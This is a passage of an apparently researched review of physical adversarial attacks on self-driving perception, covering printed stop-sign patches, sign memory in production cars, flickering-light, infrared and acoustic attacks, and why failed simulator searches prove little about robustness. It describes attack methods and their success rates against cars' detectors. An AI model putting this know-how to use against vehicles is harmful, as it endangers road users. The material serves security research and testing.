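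The baseline is uncertain elsewhere too. The results for the redesigned attacks omit YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The researchers say that they included only cases in which the car never violated the clean sign, which implies that it sometimes did in the omitted cases. Yet their original results give a violation rate of zero for clean signs at all three speeds. That zero is most reliable for the six combinations of detector and speed that they kept, but even there, no violations in ten runs is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to 26 per cent.

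Deleting detections at random also assumes that each frame is independent of its neighbours. In real film, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to come in runs. If a detector misses the sign in 60 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is under 5 per cent. That chance rises to 60 per cent if all six frames always give the same result. Clustered misses would make it easier for an attack to get a sign off the tracker's list, but clustered detections would make it easier for the tracker to add the sign in the first place. The net effect could go either way, and the team could have measured it by replaying the detections in their original order.

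The zero result does not extend to other objects either. In a test with a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian, the original pattern led to a collision in 47 per cent of runs on average, although it was not designed with braking in mind. SysAdv raised this to 82 per cent. The original pattern happened to work well at the distances that matter for braking. Against YOLO v2, for example, it hid the pedestrian in 86 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres and 96 per cent between 20 and 25. An attack's success against the detector can therefore predict what the car does, if researchers measure it at those distances.

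### Production cars that remember a sign

The driving software in these simulations came from open-source projects and research code, and a manufacturer's software may work differently. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same group, tested attacks on cars that people can buy. It appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025.

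The cars were four of these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which four, and labelled them C1 to C4. All four can recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

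The manufacturers do not publish their software, so the researchers used *transfer attacks*, designing each pattern to fool a public model and hoping that it would also fool the car. They reproduced RP2, SIB and FTE, the three sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, and optimised each against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. A person drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun.

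Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' transfer tests. FTE, which had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, did not fool any of these four.

The two successes show that a printed pattern, designed without access to the car's software, can reliably stop a production car from displaying a stop sign. The 28 failures are weaker evidence, because three failed runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the results, since no combination gave mixed outcomes. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems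 sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

While investigating why there were so many failures, the researchers found that some cars store signs in memory. They parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past its location. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign in every run, even after a minute, but C1 never did. They call this behaviour *spatial memorisation*, because the car keeps the sign until it passes the sign's location, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

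This changes what an attack has to achieve. To hide a sign, the pattern must work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. A fake sign has to work at only one such moment. Suppose that the approach has $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and that the attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

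$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1 - f_j).$$

With five stretches and a 50 per cent chance in each, a hiding attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and a fake sign about 97 per cent of the time. The number of stretches is $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is now the distance at which the detector first finds the sign, $v$ is the speed and $t$ is the time needed to store a sign. The researchers applied this calculation to attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector, averaging over common speeds and a range of storage times. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, FTE's from 47.5 to 5.2, and SIB's from 87.1 to 45.1.

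Memory only partly explains the 28 failures. All six attack combinations failed against C1, which has no spatial memory, while C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does remember signs. Some attacks probably failed simply because a pattern designed on a public model did not fool a different one.

The slow driving may also have made the attack harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. By the researchers' formula, the faster car has a sixth as many chances to store the sign, so an attack that failed on the rooftop might succeed on a road. With an ordinary tracker, slow driving instead helps the attacker, as ShapeShifter's success at 10 mph illustrates.

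Wang, Xie and colleagues' calculation can also understate an attack's effect, because it scores whether the car displays the sign and leaves out braking. The SIB attack was weakest between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in 56.6 per cent of frames. If a car first stores the sign at that distance, the calculation counts the attack as a failure, although a car travelling at 25 mph would already be too close to stop before the line.

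### Models that drive from camera images

Some newer systems replace the separate detector and tracker with an *end-to-end driving model*, a single machine-learning model that takes in the sensor data and outputs either the controls or a short path for the car to follow. Wong and colleagues' tests in CARLA show that whether fooling such a model lets an attacker control the car depends on what the attacker wants.

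Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, but patches designed to steer it failed at first. The steering patches aimed at TCP bent the path that the model produced to the left on a straight road and weakened a right turn at a corner. The steering commands barely changed, however, because the GPS rule already described for TCP, which NEAT shares, overrode the model's direction. With this rule switched off in TCP, the patches pushed the car out of its lane. With it off in NEAT, the car still made the turn, probably because the controller that converts the path into steering smoothed out the error. In another test, a constant left turn replaced the model's output in TCP and NEAT, without any patch. The cars stayed in lane with the rule on and left it with the rule off.

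The rule corrects direction but not speed, which probably explains why the stopping patches still worked. An attacker who knew both the model and this rule could look for a patch that bends the path slightly less than the rule allows, much as SysAdv uses the braking distance. Wong and colleagues suggest that future threat models should include such knowledge.

Other sensors may offer less protection than hoped. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, that combine cameras with LiDAR. The attacks disturbed only the camera images, simulating blur from sound waves aimed at the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that create ghost objects. The attacker could not query the driving program or see inside it. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99 per cent. Disturbing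 the images only at intervals also caused severe failures.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that froze at the start would lose 99 per cent of its score without hitting anything, so the drop alone does not show how dangerous the failure was. All the runs used the same 1.1-kilometre route through one virtual town. The experiment shows that these programs may not cope with a disturbed camera even when the LiDAR is working. It provides no evidence about patches, which affect only a small part of the image and must still work after being printed.

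### The gap between the simulated car and the real one

Each of these experiments leaves out a different part of the path from a printed pattern to a crash. Wang and colleagues used real printed signs, but filmed them with a phone and simulated the vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether an attack carries over to the model in the car, using real signs, real cameras and manufacturers' own software, but a person did the driving. Wong and colleagues and Sahu and colleagues ran their experiments entirely in CARLA. They tested whether the driving program compensates for an error, assuming that a real camera would record the same disturbance.

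Running the whole software stack in simulation lets researchers see when errors occur, and switch off one rule or change one braking rate to find out what was protecting the car. But the results describe only the simulated stack, and a manufacturer's stack may differ. Its tracker may keep a sign in memory longer, its planner may brake earlier, and its map may already contain the sign. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for testing attacks in CARLA, also supports tests with physical hardware and a whole vehicle in the loop, which could replace some of the simulation's assumptions with measurements. A stop-sign test of this kind would need a car that brakes on its own for a printed sign, and none of the experiments described here included one.

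## Why does a failed search for attacks show so little?

Each successful attack puts an upper limit on how robust a system can be, and a failed attack doesn't change that limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls robustness "a negative goal" because it requires that no attack works.

Suppose a team tests patches at many places along a road. Let $S(a,s)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds in situation $s$ and 0 if it fails, and let $A$ again be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. The system's true robustness is the share of situations in which nothing in $A$ works:

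$$R = 1 - \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{a \in A} S(a,s)\Big]$$

The team can try only a subset $T$ of these attacks. The best attack in $T$ cannot beat the best attack in $A$, so the measured robustness $R_T$ is at least as high as $R$. If one attack works at 20 of 100 places, robustness is at most 80 per cent. If a second attack works at 30 places, including 10 of those 20, robustness is at most 60 per cent. If the second attack had failed everywhere, the limit would have stayed at 80 per cent. If no attack works anywhere, the limit stays at 100 per cent, where it was before testing.

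The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point in 1972, when he wrote that testing a program can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, however, he accepted that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are finitely many. The number of possible patches is also finite, but there are far too many to try them all.

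A search can fail on a vulnerable system for three reasons: the optimiser was too weak to find an attack that works, the researchers tried too narrow a family of attacks, or the simulator lacks a physical effect that a real attacker could use. Better searching inside the simulator can fix only the first two.

### When the optimiser gets stuck

A typical search follows the gradient in small steps, moving every colour value in the pattern $p$ slightly in the direction that lowers the detector's score $L$:

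$$p_{n+1} = p_n - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_p L)$$

The computer calculates the gradient backwards through every operation between the pattern and the detector's output. Suppose that the renderer finishes by rounding each colour to one of 256 levels, as ordinary image formats require. A tiny change in the pattern almost never pushes a colour to the next level, so the rendered image $I$ stays the same and its derivative is zero. The chain rule then gives

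$$\nabla_p L = \Big(\frac{\partial I}{\partial p}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_I L = 0.$$

If the gradient is zero, a search that updates the pattern by the gradient's sign never changes it, because the sign of zero is zero. The search can run for a million steps and finish with the pattern it started from. The log will show a million steps without a successful attack, as it would for a detector that no patch could fool.

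Once someone notices the problem, they can easily fix it by keeping the rounding when rendering the image and leaving it out when calculating the gradient. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used a similar substitution for a whole 3D renderer in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel in the image is approximately a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern $x$, plus a constant. The rendered image is therefore approximately $Mx + b$, which has a simple gradient. They modified a renderer to output which part of the surface each screen pixel showed, built $M$ and $b$ from that, and recalculated both for every new pose.

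Detectors also contain steps like this. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first proposes many boxes that might contain an object and discards most of the overlapping ones, then labels the rest. The discarding step has no usable gradient. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by running the first stage normally at every step of the search, treating the surviving boxes as fixed, and optimising the pattern against the labels of all of them at once.

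Even with a correct gradient, whether a search finds an attack can depend on the size of its steps. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found that large steps along the raw gradient often stalled. Their search worked when they used only the gradient's sign and changed each colour value by one level per step, for hundreds or thousands of steps. Their explanation is that the network behaves like a huge number of small flat facets joined at angles, so the slope of one facet is a poor guide to the slope several facets away. A team that stopped after trying large steps would have reported finding no attack.

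Carlini and colleagues list checks that can expose a broken search. One is to allow unlimited changes to the pattern. An attacker who may paint over the whole sign should always succeed, so if the attack still fails, the search is at fault. Another is to run a search that uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. This should usually do worse than a search with gradients, so if it does better, the gradients are misleading. A third is to double the number of steps, which should make no difference if the search has finished. Carlini and colleagues warn that a search can pass all their checks and still be inadequate.

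### Too few kinds of attack

A search can also run as intended but cover the wrong attacks. Before the optimiser starts, researchers decide where the pattern may go, which viewing conditions to consider and what the pattern should achieve, and the optimiser looks for the best pattern within those choices. SysAdv, for example, succeeded where earlier attacks on simulated cars had failed, largely because its designers chose different distances.

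A long list of attacks can make a test look broader than it is. The *MetAdv* platform includes 23 digital attacks and 10 physical ones. Two of the digital attacks are FGSM, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and PGD, which takes many smaller steps. Anything that makes the gradient unreliable can cause both to fail. Carlini and colleagues advise against counting nearly identical attacks as separate evidence, and recommend running one of them alongside a method that works differently.

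Some researchers state the limit openly. *UniAda* (2026), which presents an attack on end-to-end driving models, says that its findings are limited to the parameter space it explored and that those on real-world video come from one model. A null result reported this way is useful because readers can tell which attacks were not tried.

### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

Both problems played a part in an early dispute about physical attacks on cars. By 2017, researchers had shown that an adversarial image could still fool a classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole picture, after being printed and photographed from close up. That July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) asked in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* whether this would also be true for a camera in a moving car, which sees a sign from many distances and angles.

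In one study, researchers photographed stop signs from a car window, then used three standard attacks to alter 100 of the pictures so that the YOLO detector would miss the sign. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was like seeing a real sign from a few metres away. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign in these photographs.

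| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast Sign attack (one step) | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack (20 steps) | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres the attacks made no clear difference. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. It rarely made mistakes. In one case it mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. The team argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames, and concluded that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

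The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. At half a metre, two of the three attacks roughly halved the detection rate, which is hard to call no effect. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who did much of the early work on adversarial examples, made this objection in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected even the unaltered sign in only 28 of 100 photographs, so the comparison at that distance is based on few detections.

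The search was also weak. The researchers designed each pattern for a single photograph, so the search didn't favour patterns that worked at other distances. They set the optimiser to push all of YOLO's output towards zero, including the numbers that give the position of each box, and acknowledged that this wasted effort on outputs unrelated to the stop sign. To be generous to the attacker, they allowed very large changes, up to 51 levels out of 255 per colour, but this doesn't make up for a poorly chosen objective. Their iterative attack took only 20 steps of 10 levels each, which is coarse compared with the single-level steps that three of the same researchers used successfully a few months later.

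OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) replied within about a week. It confirmed that standard attacks are fragile, since enlarging one adversarial picture by a factor of 1.002 stopped it from fooling the classifier. The researchers then optimised new pictures over many scales and viewpoints, and these kept fooling the classifier. Anish Athalye, who worked on the reply, said in Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See* that the team had reproduced the null result "in a sense" and then asked whether a determined attacker could get past it.

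Athalye and colleagues tested their method, Expectation over Transformation, on 1,000 images with randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4 per cent of random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in two.

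These were classifiers, though, and a car needs a detector, which has to find the object before labelling it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on printed signs and stickers that Evtimov and colleagues had designed to fool a sign classifier. Their paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, used the Evtimov group's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones, and the result was so clear that the researchers saw no point in significance tests.

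The researchers gave good reasons why detectors might be harder to fool than classifiers. The classifier had received a small, tightly cropped picture of the sign, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own boxes, never quite accurately, so a pattern would also have to work when the sign shifts within the box. They were careful to put "currently" in the title, and wrote that they did not claim detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on one. Their test could not have shown much more than that, because it included no pattern designed against a detector.

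By December, three of the four had designed one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry optimised a pattern against Faster R-CNN over 60 frames from 12 videos of cars approaching stop signs. When they digitally inserted the most extreme of their three patterns into video, the detector found the sign in 1 of 40 frames. It found the printed version in 78 of 209 frames, or 37 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for an unaltered sign nearby. The printed sign was 30 inches across and the unaltered one 20, which probably makes the attack look weaker than it was. The attack was much more effective when the sign was seen against trees than against the sky. By their counts, the detector found the attacked sign in 17 per cent of frames and the clean one in 92 per cent against trees, compared with 49 and 63 per cent against the sky. Their two less extreme patterns made little difference once printed.

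In the same paper, the researchers also tried confining the pattern to a small area, like a sticker on part of the sign, but this worked only occasionally, at long range. But in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used two rectangular stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85.0 per cent of video frames indoors and 63.5 per cent outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign did so in 85.6 and 72.5 per cent. They published no matching rates for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused all of these misses.

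Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random in each round of the search. The patterns were also too pixelated to work from far away, so they penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which extended the range. If they had stopped after the first attempt, their null result would have seemed to confirm the earlier ones.

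The sticker result doesn't fully overturn the one from December, because the two teams attacked different detectors. When Eykholt and colleagues ran their sticker videos through Faster R-CNN, it missed the sign in 58.9 per cent of frames indoors but only 18.9 per cent outdoors. But they had optimised the stickers for YOLO v2, so the low outdoor figure is weak evidence of how well stickers designed for Faster R-CNN could work.

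At about the same time, Chen and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation to optimise whole stop signs to fool Faster R-CNN. They changed only the red part, so that a person could still read the white lettering. In a parking lot, they drove towards the printed signs at 5 to 15 mph from about 200 feet away, with a real stop sign beside each as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the first altered sign as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, the second in none of 445 and the third in none of 367.

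In indoor photographs taken at an angle of 60 degrees, the detector read all three of the team's signs correctly. The team attributed this to leaving that kind of distortion out of the search. The signs also transferred poorly to other models. When one of them was tested on seven other detectors in 15 photographs each, six detected the sign every time. A test that used only this sign would have given those six detectors a perfect record, although the team had not designed a sign against any of them.

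Researchers were still attacking YOLO and Faster R-CNN in 2018, but their search for attacks had improved since July 2017. The general claim that physical patterns cannot fool detectors across distance and angle was wrong. The argument about majority voting held up better, since a tracker protected the simulated cars of Wang and colleagues from the original attacks, but not from SysAdv. Chen and colleagues said it remained to be shown whether their kind of attack would work on a real safety-critical system.

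### Why average accuracy is not enough

A realistic simulator doesn't necessarily make a null result trustworthy, because researchers usually measure realism as an average over many conditions, and an attacker can choose the condition. Ordinary testing differs from security testing in the same way. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may be able to search for it directly.

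Suppose a simulator correctly predicts whether a pattern works for 9,999 of every 10,000 patterns. If the threat model allows a trillion patterns, the simulator is still wrong about 100 million of them. A team that finds no successful attack in the simulator may have tested none of these. An attacker needs only one pattern that the simulator wrongly shows as harmless, and can look for it with printed signs and a camera, or with a different renderer. Real simulators' errors also tend to cluster. The errors that Yuan and Zhang found in pasted patterns were worst in close, steep views, which an attacker could deliberately choose.

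An attack can succeed with a much rougher model of the world than a claim of robustness needs. Athalye and colleagues point out that capturing the true range of viewing conditions would require a perfect model of the physics. They approximated it with random lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours, and the turtle still fooled the classifier. Their approximation only had to be good enough for one pattern to keep fooling the classifier, whereas a claim of robustness would need it to be good enough for every pattern in the set.

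Real attackers may be less capable than this reasoning assumes. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" opponent, but they also note that few people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars. Testers who only want to rule out attacks by bored teenagers can reasonably use a weaker search, provided they state this in the threat model. A failed search also shows more as the search improves. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful and determined attacker cannot make a system fail, this is strong evidence that random events won't either.

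### Rerunning the same tests after a repair

Developers who find a failure in the simulator usually change the software and run the tests again. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, warn against treating the eventual pass as proof of safety. They cite the "pesticide paradox", which they trace to Beizer (1990). Just as a pesticide leaves the insects it cannot kill, correcting software until it passes a fixed set of tests leaves the bugs those tests cannot find.

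The problem is worse for attacks than for ordinary bugs. Suppose a team finds 12 patches that hide a stop sign from a detector, retrains the detector on pictures of them, and tests the same 12 again. None of them hides the sign any more. The team would have kept retraining until this happened, so the result does not show whether the detector has learned to ignore patches or has only memorised 12 pictures. An attacker would start a new search against the retrained detector.

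Rerunning the search method is also not enough if the developers trained the model against it. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple form of this training, in which the model sees only examples from the one-step attack. The model can end up resisting that attack almost perfectly because its gradients no longer guide the attack toward patterns that fool it. Those patterns still exist, and a different method may find them.

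Koopman and his co-authors add that even with a perfect simulator, testers must still decide which events to simulate, and that each repair calls for new test cases. Data from ordinary, human-driven cars can supply new cases of rare road events, but it will include few adversarial patches, because hardly anyone puts them on real roads. New patches for testing have to come from a fresh search against the repaired software, preferably by people who did not design the repair.

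## Can an attacker use effects that the simulator leaves out?

A search in a simulator cannot find an attack that depends on something the simulator lacks. A virtual street contains what its programmers chose to model, such as the shape of the road, the colours of surfaces and the position of the sun. A real camera also responds to infrared light, vibration, and lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. An *omitted effect* is a physical effect that matters to the real system but is not modelled in the simulator.

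Let $x$ be everything the simulator represents about a scene and $u$ everything it leaves out. The real camera's image $C(x,u)$ depends on both, while the rendered image $R(x)$ depends only on $x$. If an attacker changes $u$ and nothing else, the two images respond differently:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial u} \neq 0, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial u} = 0.$$

An attack on $u$ changes the image the model receives on the road, which may make it fail, but leaves the image in the simulator unchanged. A model that reads the clean sign correctly in the simulator will therefore also read it correctly there under every attack on $u$, however vulnerable it is in reality. Since vulnerable and robust systems produce identical test logs, the null result is no evidence either way about attacks of this kind. A programmer can fix a gradient that rounding has made zero and search again, but here the search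 has no variable to adjust.

How much the omitted effects matter depends on the threat model. An attack that fools a detector with a flickering lamp contradicts a claim that the detector is robust to physical attacks in general, but not a claim that covers only patches printed in ordinary ink. Omitted effects can also matter for patches. For example, a pattern printed in ink that strongly reflects infrared might look plain to a person and in the simulator but stand out in a camera image.

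Checking the simulator against ordinary driving footage may not reveal the problem, because an attacker can choose a value of $u$ that such footage almost never contains. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94 per cent report some measurement or validation of the reality gap, but only 61 studies report measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even a study that covered all four would miss an effect absent from its reference recordings.

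### Light that flickers during the exposure

Many car cameras, including those that Tesla and Baidu use, have CMOS sensors with a *rolling shutter*, which exposes a picture row by row. A *global shutter* exposes all the rows at once, but it needs extra memory on the chip and costs more. With a rolling shutter, a lamp that switches on and off quickly lights only some of the rows, so the picture shows horizontal stripes even though people see a steady light.

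Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for the effect. In simplified form, if the exposure of row $v$ begins at time $v t_r$ and lasts for $t_e$, the light that the row collects is proportional to

$$\alpha t_e + \beta \int_{v t_r}^{v t_r + t_e} g(t)\,dt$$

where $\alpha$ is the brightness of the daylight, $\beta$ that of the lamp at full power, and $g(t)$ the lamp's output at time $t$, from 0 to 1. Game engines normally draw a whole frame from the state of the scene at one instant, which amounts to setting $t_r$ to zero. Every row then collects the same light. A flickering lamp can make the whole sign brighter or darker from one frame to the next, but no choice of $g$ can produce a stripe. The simulator leaves out the row-by-row exposure in the sensor, so even a perfect model of the lamp and the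 sign would not help.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, demonstrated the effect by pointing a flickering laser at seven real cameras, from cheap internet-connected models to semi-professional surveillance equipment. To measure the harm to object detection, they added simulated stripes to recorded driving and surveillance video. With well-chosen settings, the stripes hid up to 75 per cent of the objects that the detectors had found in the original video. The team checked its model of the stripes against measurements from two of the cameras. The attackers could not choose where in the picture the stripes fell.

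Guo and colleagues aimed for more control. They shone a flickering LED on a real stop sign and drove past at about 10 km/h in daylight, using a camera model from the hardware reference design for Baidu's Apollo. With the lamp off, the sign classifier read the sign correctly every time. An attack meant to cause any wrong reading succeeded in 81.5 per cent of frames on average when the attackers knew the classifier's internal workings, and in 73.4 per cent when they could only run it and see its output. An attack meant to make the classifier read the stop sign as a "priority road" sign succeeded in 83.2 and 82.4 per cent of frames, respectively. Randomly placed stripes had almost no effect, so the lamp alone doesn't explain the errors.

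Strong sunlight overpowers the attacker's lamp, and a long exposure blurs the stripes because neighbouring rows collect light at nearly the same time. The version of the attack that produces a chosen reading needs a sensor clipped to the victim's camera cable and can target only one vehicle at a time.

Guo and colleagues tested the classifier, not a car's driving. They wrote that simulation was probably the only safe way to learn whether the misreadings would cause accidents, but that they knew of no public driving program that responds to signs it reads on the road. The year before, Wang and colleagues had built a simulated car that does this, and had given it detection rates measured on a real road. The same approach would work for stripes, and the simulator would not need to model a rolling shutter because the errors would come from a real camera.

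### Light that people cannot see

CMOS sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which they typically record as red, purple or magenta. A filter can block this light, but many modern vehicles lack one, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025). Filters add cost and make cameras worse at seeing in low light and detecting lane markings.

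A game engine usually describes light and surfaces with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A lamp that emits only infrared has a value of zero for all three, so the simulator treats it as switched off. The virtual sign has no infrared reflectance either, so the simulation already differs from reality before the light reaches the camera.

Zimmer and colleagues cast infrared patterns onto real traffic signs and photographed them at different distances and angles and in different light. The attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time in some conditions, and it also worked from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attacker could choose which wrong label the classifier gave, which earlier infrared attacks did not allow. The equipment cost less than $50. The team assumed that the car relies on vision alone and that its camera has no infrared filter.

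In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues used a spinning display of infrared lights that an attacker can switch on remotely. They tested it on two traffic signs from up to 20 metres away, with 12 image-recognition models. The camera has to keep its shutter open for a full turn of the display, which in practice limits the attack to dawn and night. The attacker also has to know that the car's camera lacks an infrared filter.

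*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), describes earlier experiments in which researchers tried to blind cameras by shining lights at them. Infrared LEDs had no effect, which suggested that infrared lamps were harmless, while a laser pointed straight at the camera blinded it for about three seconds. The later attacks only had to change the colours on part of a sign, so the failure to blind a camera with LEDs did not rule them out. Even a test on real hardware, which includes every physical effect, can miss an attack that nobody tried.

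### Sound that blurs the picture

Some cameras have an image stabiliser, which uses motion sensors to detect shaking and then shifts the lens, the image sensor or the picture to compensate. Sound at the right pitch can make these sensors resonate and register movement that did not happen. The stabiliser then compensates for this false movement and blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Poltergeist* with a Samsung S20 phone mounted in an Audi Q3, which they drove around a city at 20 to 30 km/h. For each attack, they recorded a five-second video and ran the Faster R-CNN detector on its 150 frames. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack had the intended result.

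| Aim of the attack | City lane | City crossroads | Tunnel | Campus road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a person or car | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Make the detector report an object that isn't there | 17.1% | 75.7% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Make the detector mislabel an object | 81.4% | 54.4% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

Hiding objects was easy, which makes sense because heavy blur removes outlines. Producing a specific false object was much less reliable. The loudspeaker was inside the car, about 10 centimetres from the phone, and the team did not test the cameras of an automated vehicle. The experiment shows that the physical effect works on a real stabiliser in a moving car, but it gives little evidence that someone could cause it from the roadside.

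A simulator normally can't reproduce this attack because it models the camera as just a position, a direction and a set of lens settings. The simulated camera has no moving parts and no motion sensors feeding a stabiliser, so simulated sound cannot affect the picture.

Cameras and LiDAR have other weaknesses that a simulator may leave out. *GhostImage* describes an attack in which a cheap projector uses reflections inside the lens and the camera's automatic exposure to place patterns in the picture. The attack worked on three real cameras, with success rates of up to 100 per cent depending on the distance. Unreal Engine can draw lens flare for visual effect, but this may not match the reflections inside a particular lens. Modas and colleagues describe devices that receive a LiDAR's laser pulse and send back a delayed copy, which makes an object appear where there is none. A simulated LiDAR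 usually measures distance by tracing a straight line to the nearest surface, so there is no pulse for an attacker to copy.

### Objects that match in one simulator and differ in another

In these camera attacks, researchers found the physical effect first, and it happened to be one that a simulator leaves out. *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (Ramakrishnan, Levin and Jacobson, 2025) started from what a simulator leaves out and searched for objects that exploit it. The paper studies the simulation of solid objects that move and collide, which is common in robotics.

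A rigid-body simulator treats every object as infinitely stiff. It needs only the object's outer shape, mass, centre of mass and moment of inertia, which describes how hard the object is to spin. Real objects bend slightly, and how they bend depends on what is inside them. A deformable simulator calculates this bending by dividing the object into many small pieces. It is more accurate but much slower.

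Ramakrishnan and colleagues took a reference object and searched for a different interior that would change its motion as much as possible in the deformable simulation. They varied the stiffness and density of each small piece and left some pieces empty. If $q_{\text{ref}}$ and $q_{\text{adv}}$ are the positions of the points in the two objects at the end of the simulation, the search looks for

$$\max \int_\Omega \lVert q_{\text{adv}} - q_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \, dV$$

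over the object's volume $\Omega$, while keeping the outer shape, mass, centre of mass and moment of inertia the same. Because these are the only properties that the rigid-body simulator uses, it gives both objects the same motion. No number of runs in that simulator could distinguish them. The arrangement of materials inside the object is the $u$ of the earlier argument.

The team simulated the reference objects in Bullet, a rigid-body simulator, and the altered objects in PolyFEM, a deformable one. It designed the altered objects in its own third simulator, so the effect did not depend on quirks of that simulator. A reference rabbit fell into a bin, while the altered rabbit bounced off the rim. A stack of three cubes stayed upright when a reference cube hit it, but fell over when the cubes were altered. Small differences in the first collision grew with each later one, so the objects did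 not have to differ much at the start.

The team built none of these objects, so the evidence comes entirely from comparing simulators. It kept each material property within the range of real stiff materials (for stiffness, from plastics to tungsten carbide), but a particular combination of stiffness and density might not exist. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how hard the objects would be to manufacture or how often similar ones occur by accident. Each test also followed a single path with no randomness, so a slightly different throw might remove the effect. The experiment shows that a simulator can miss differences that have large effects in a more detailed model. It does not show that anyone could exploit this physically, and it has no direct bearing on whether a camera reads a stop sign.

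### Adding the missing effects

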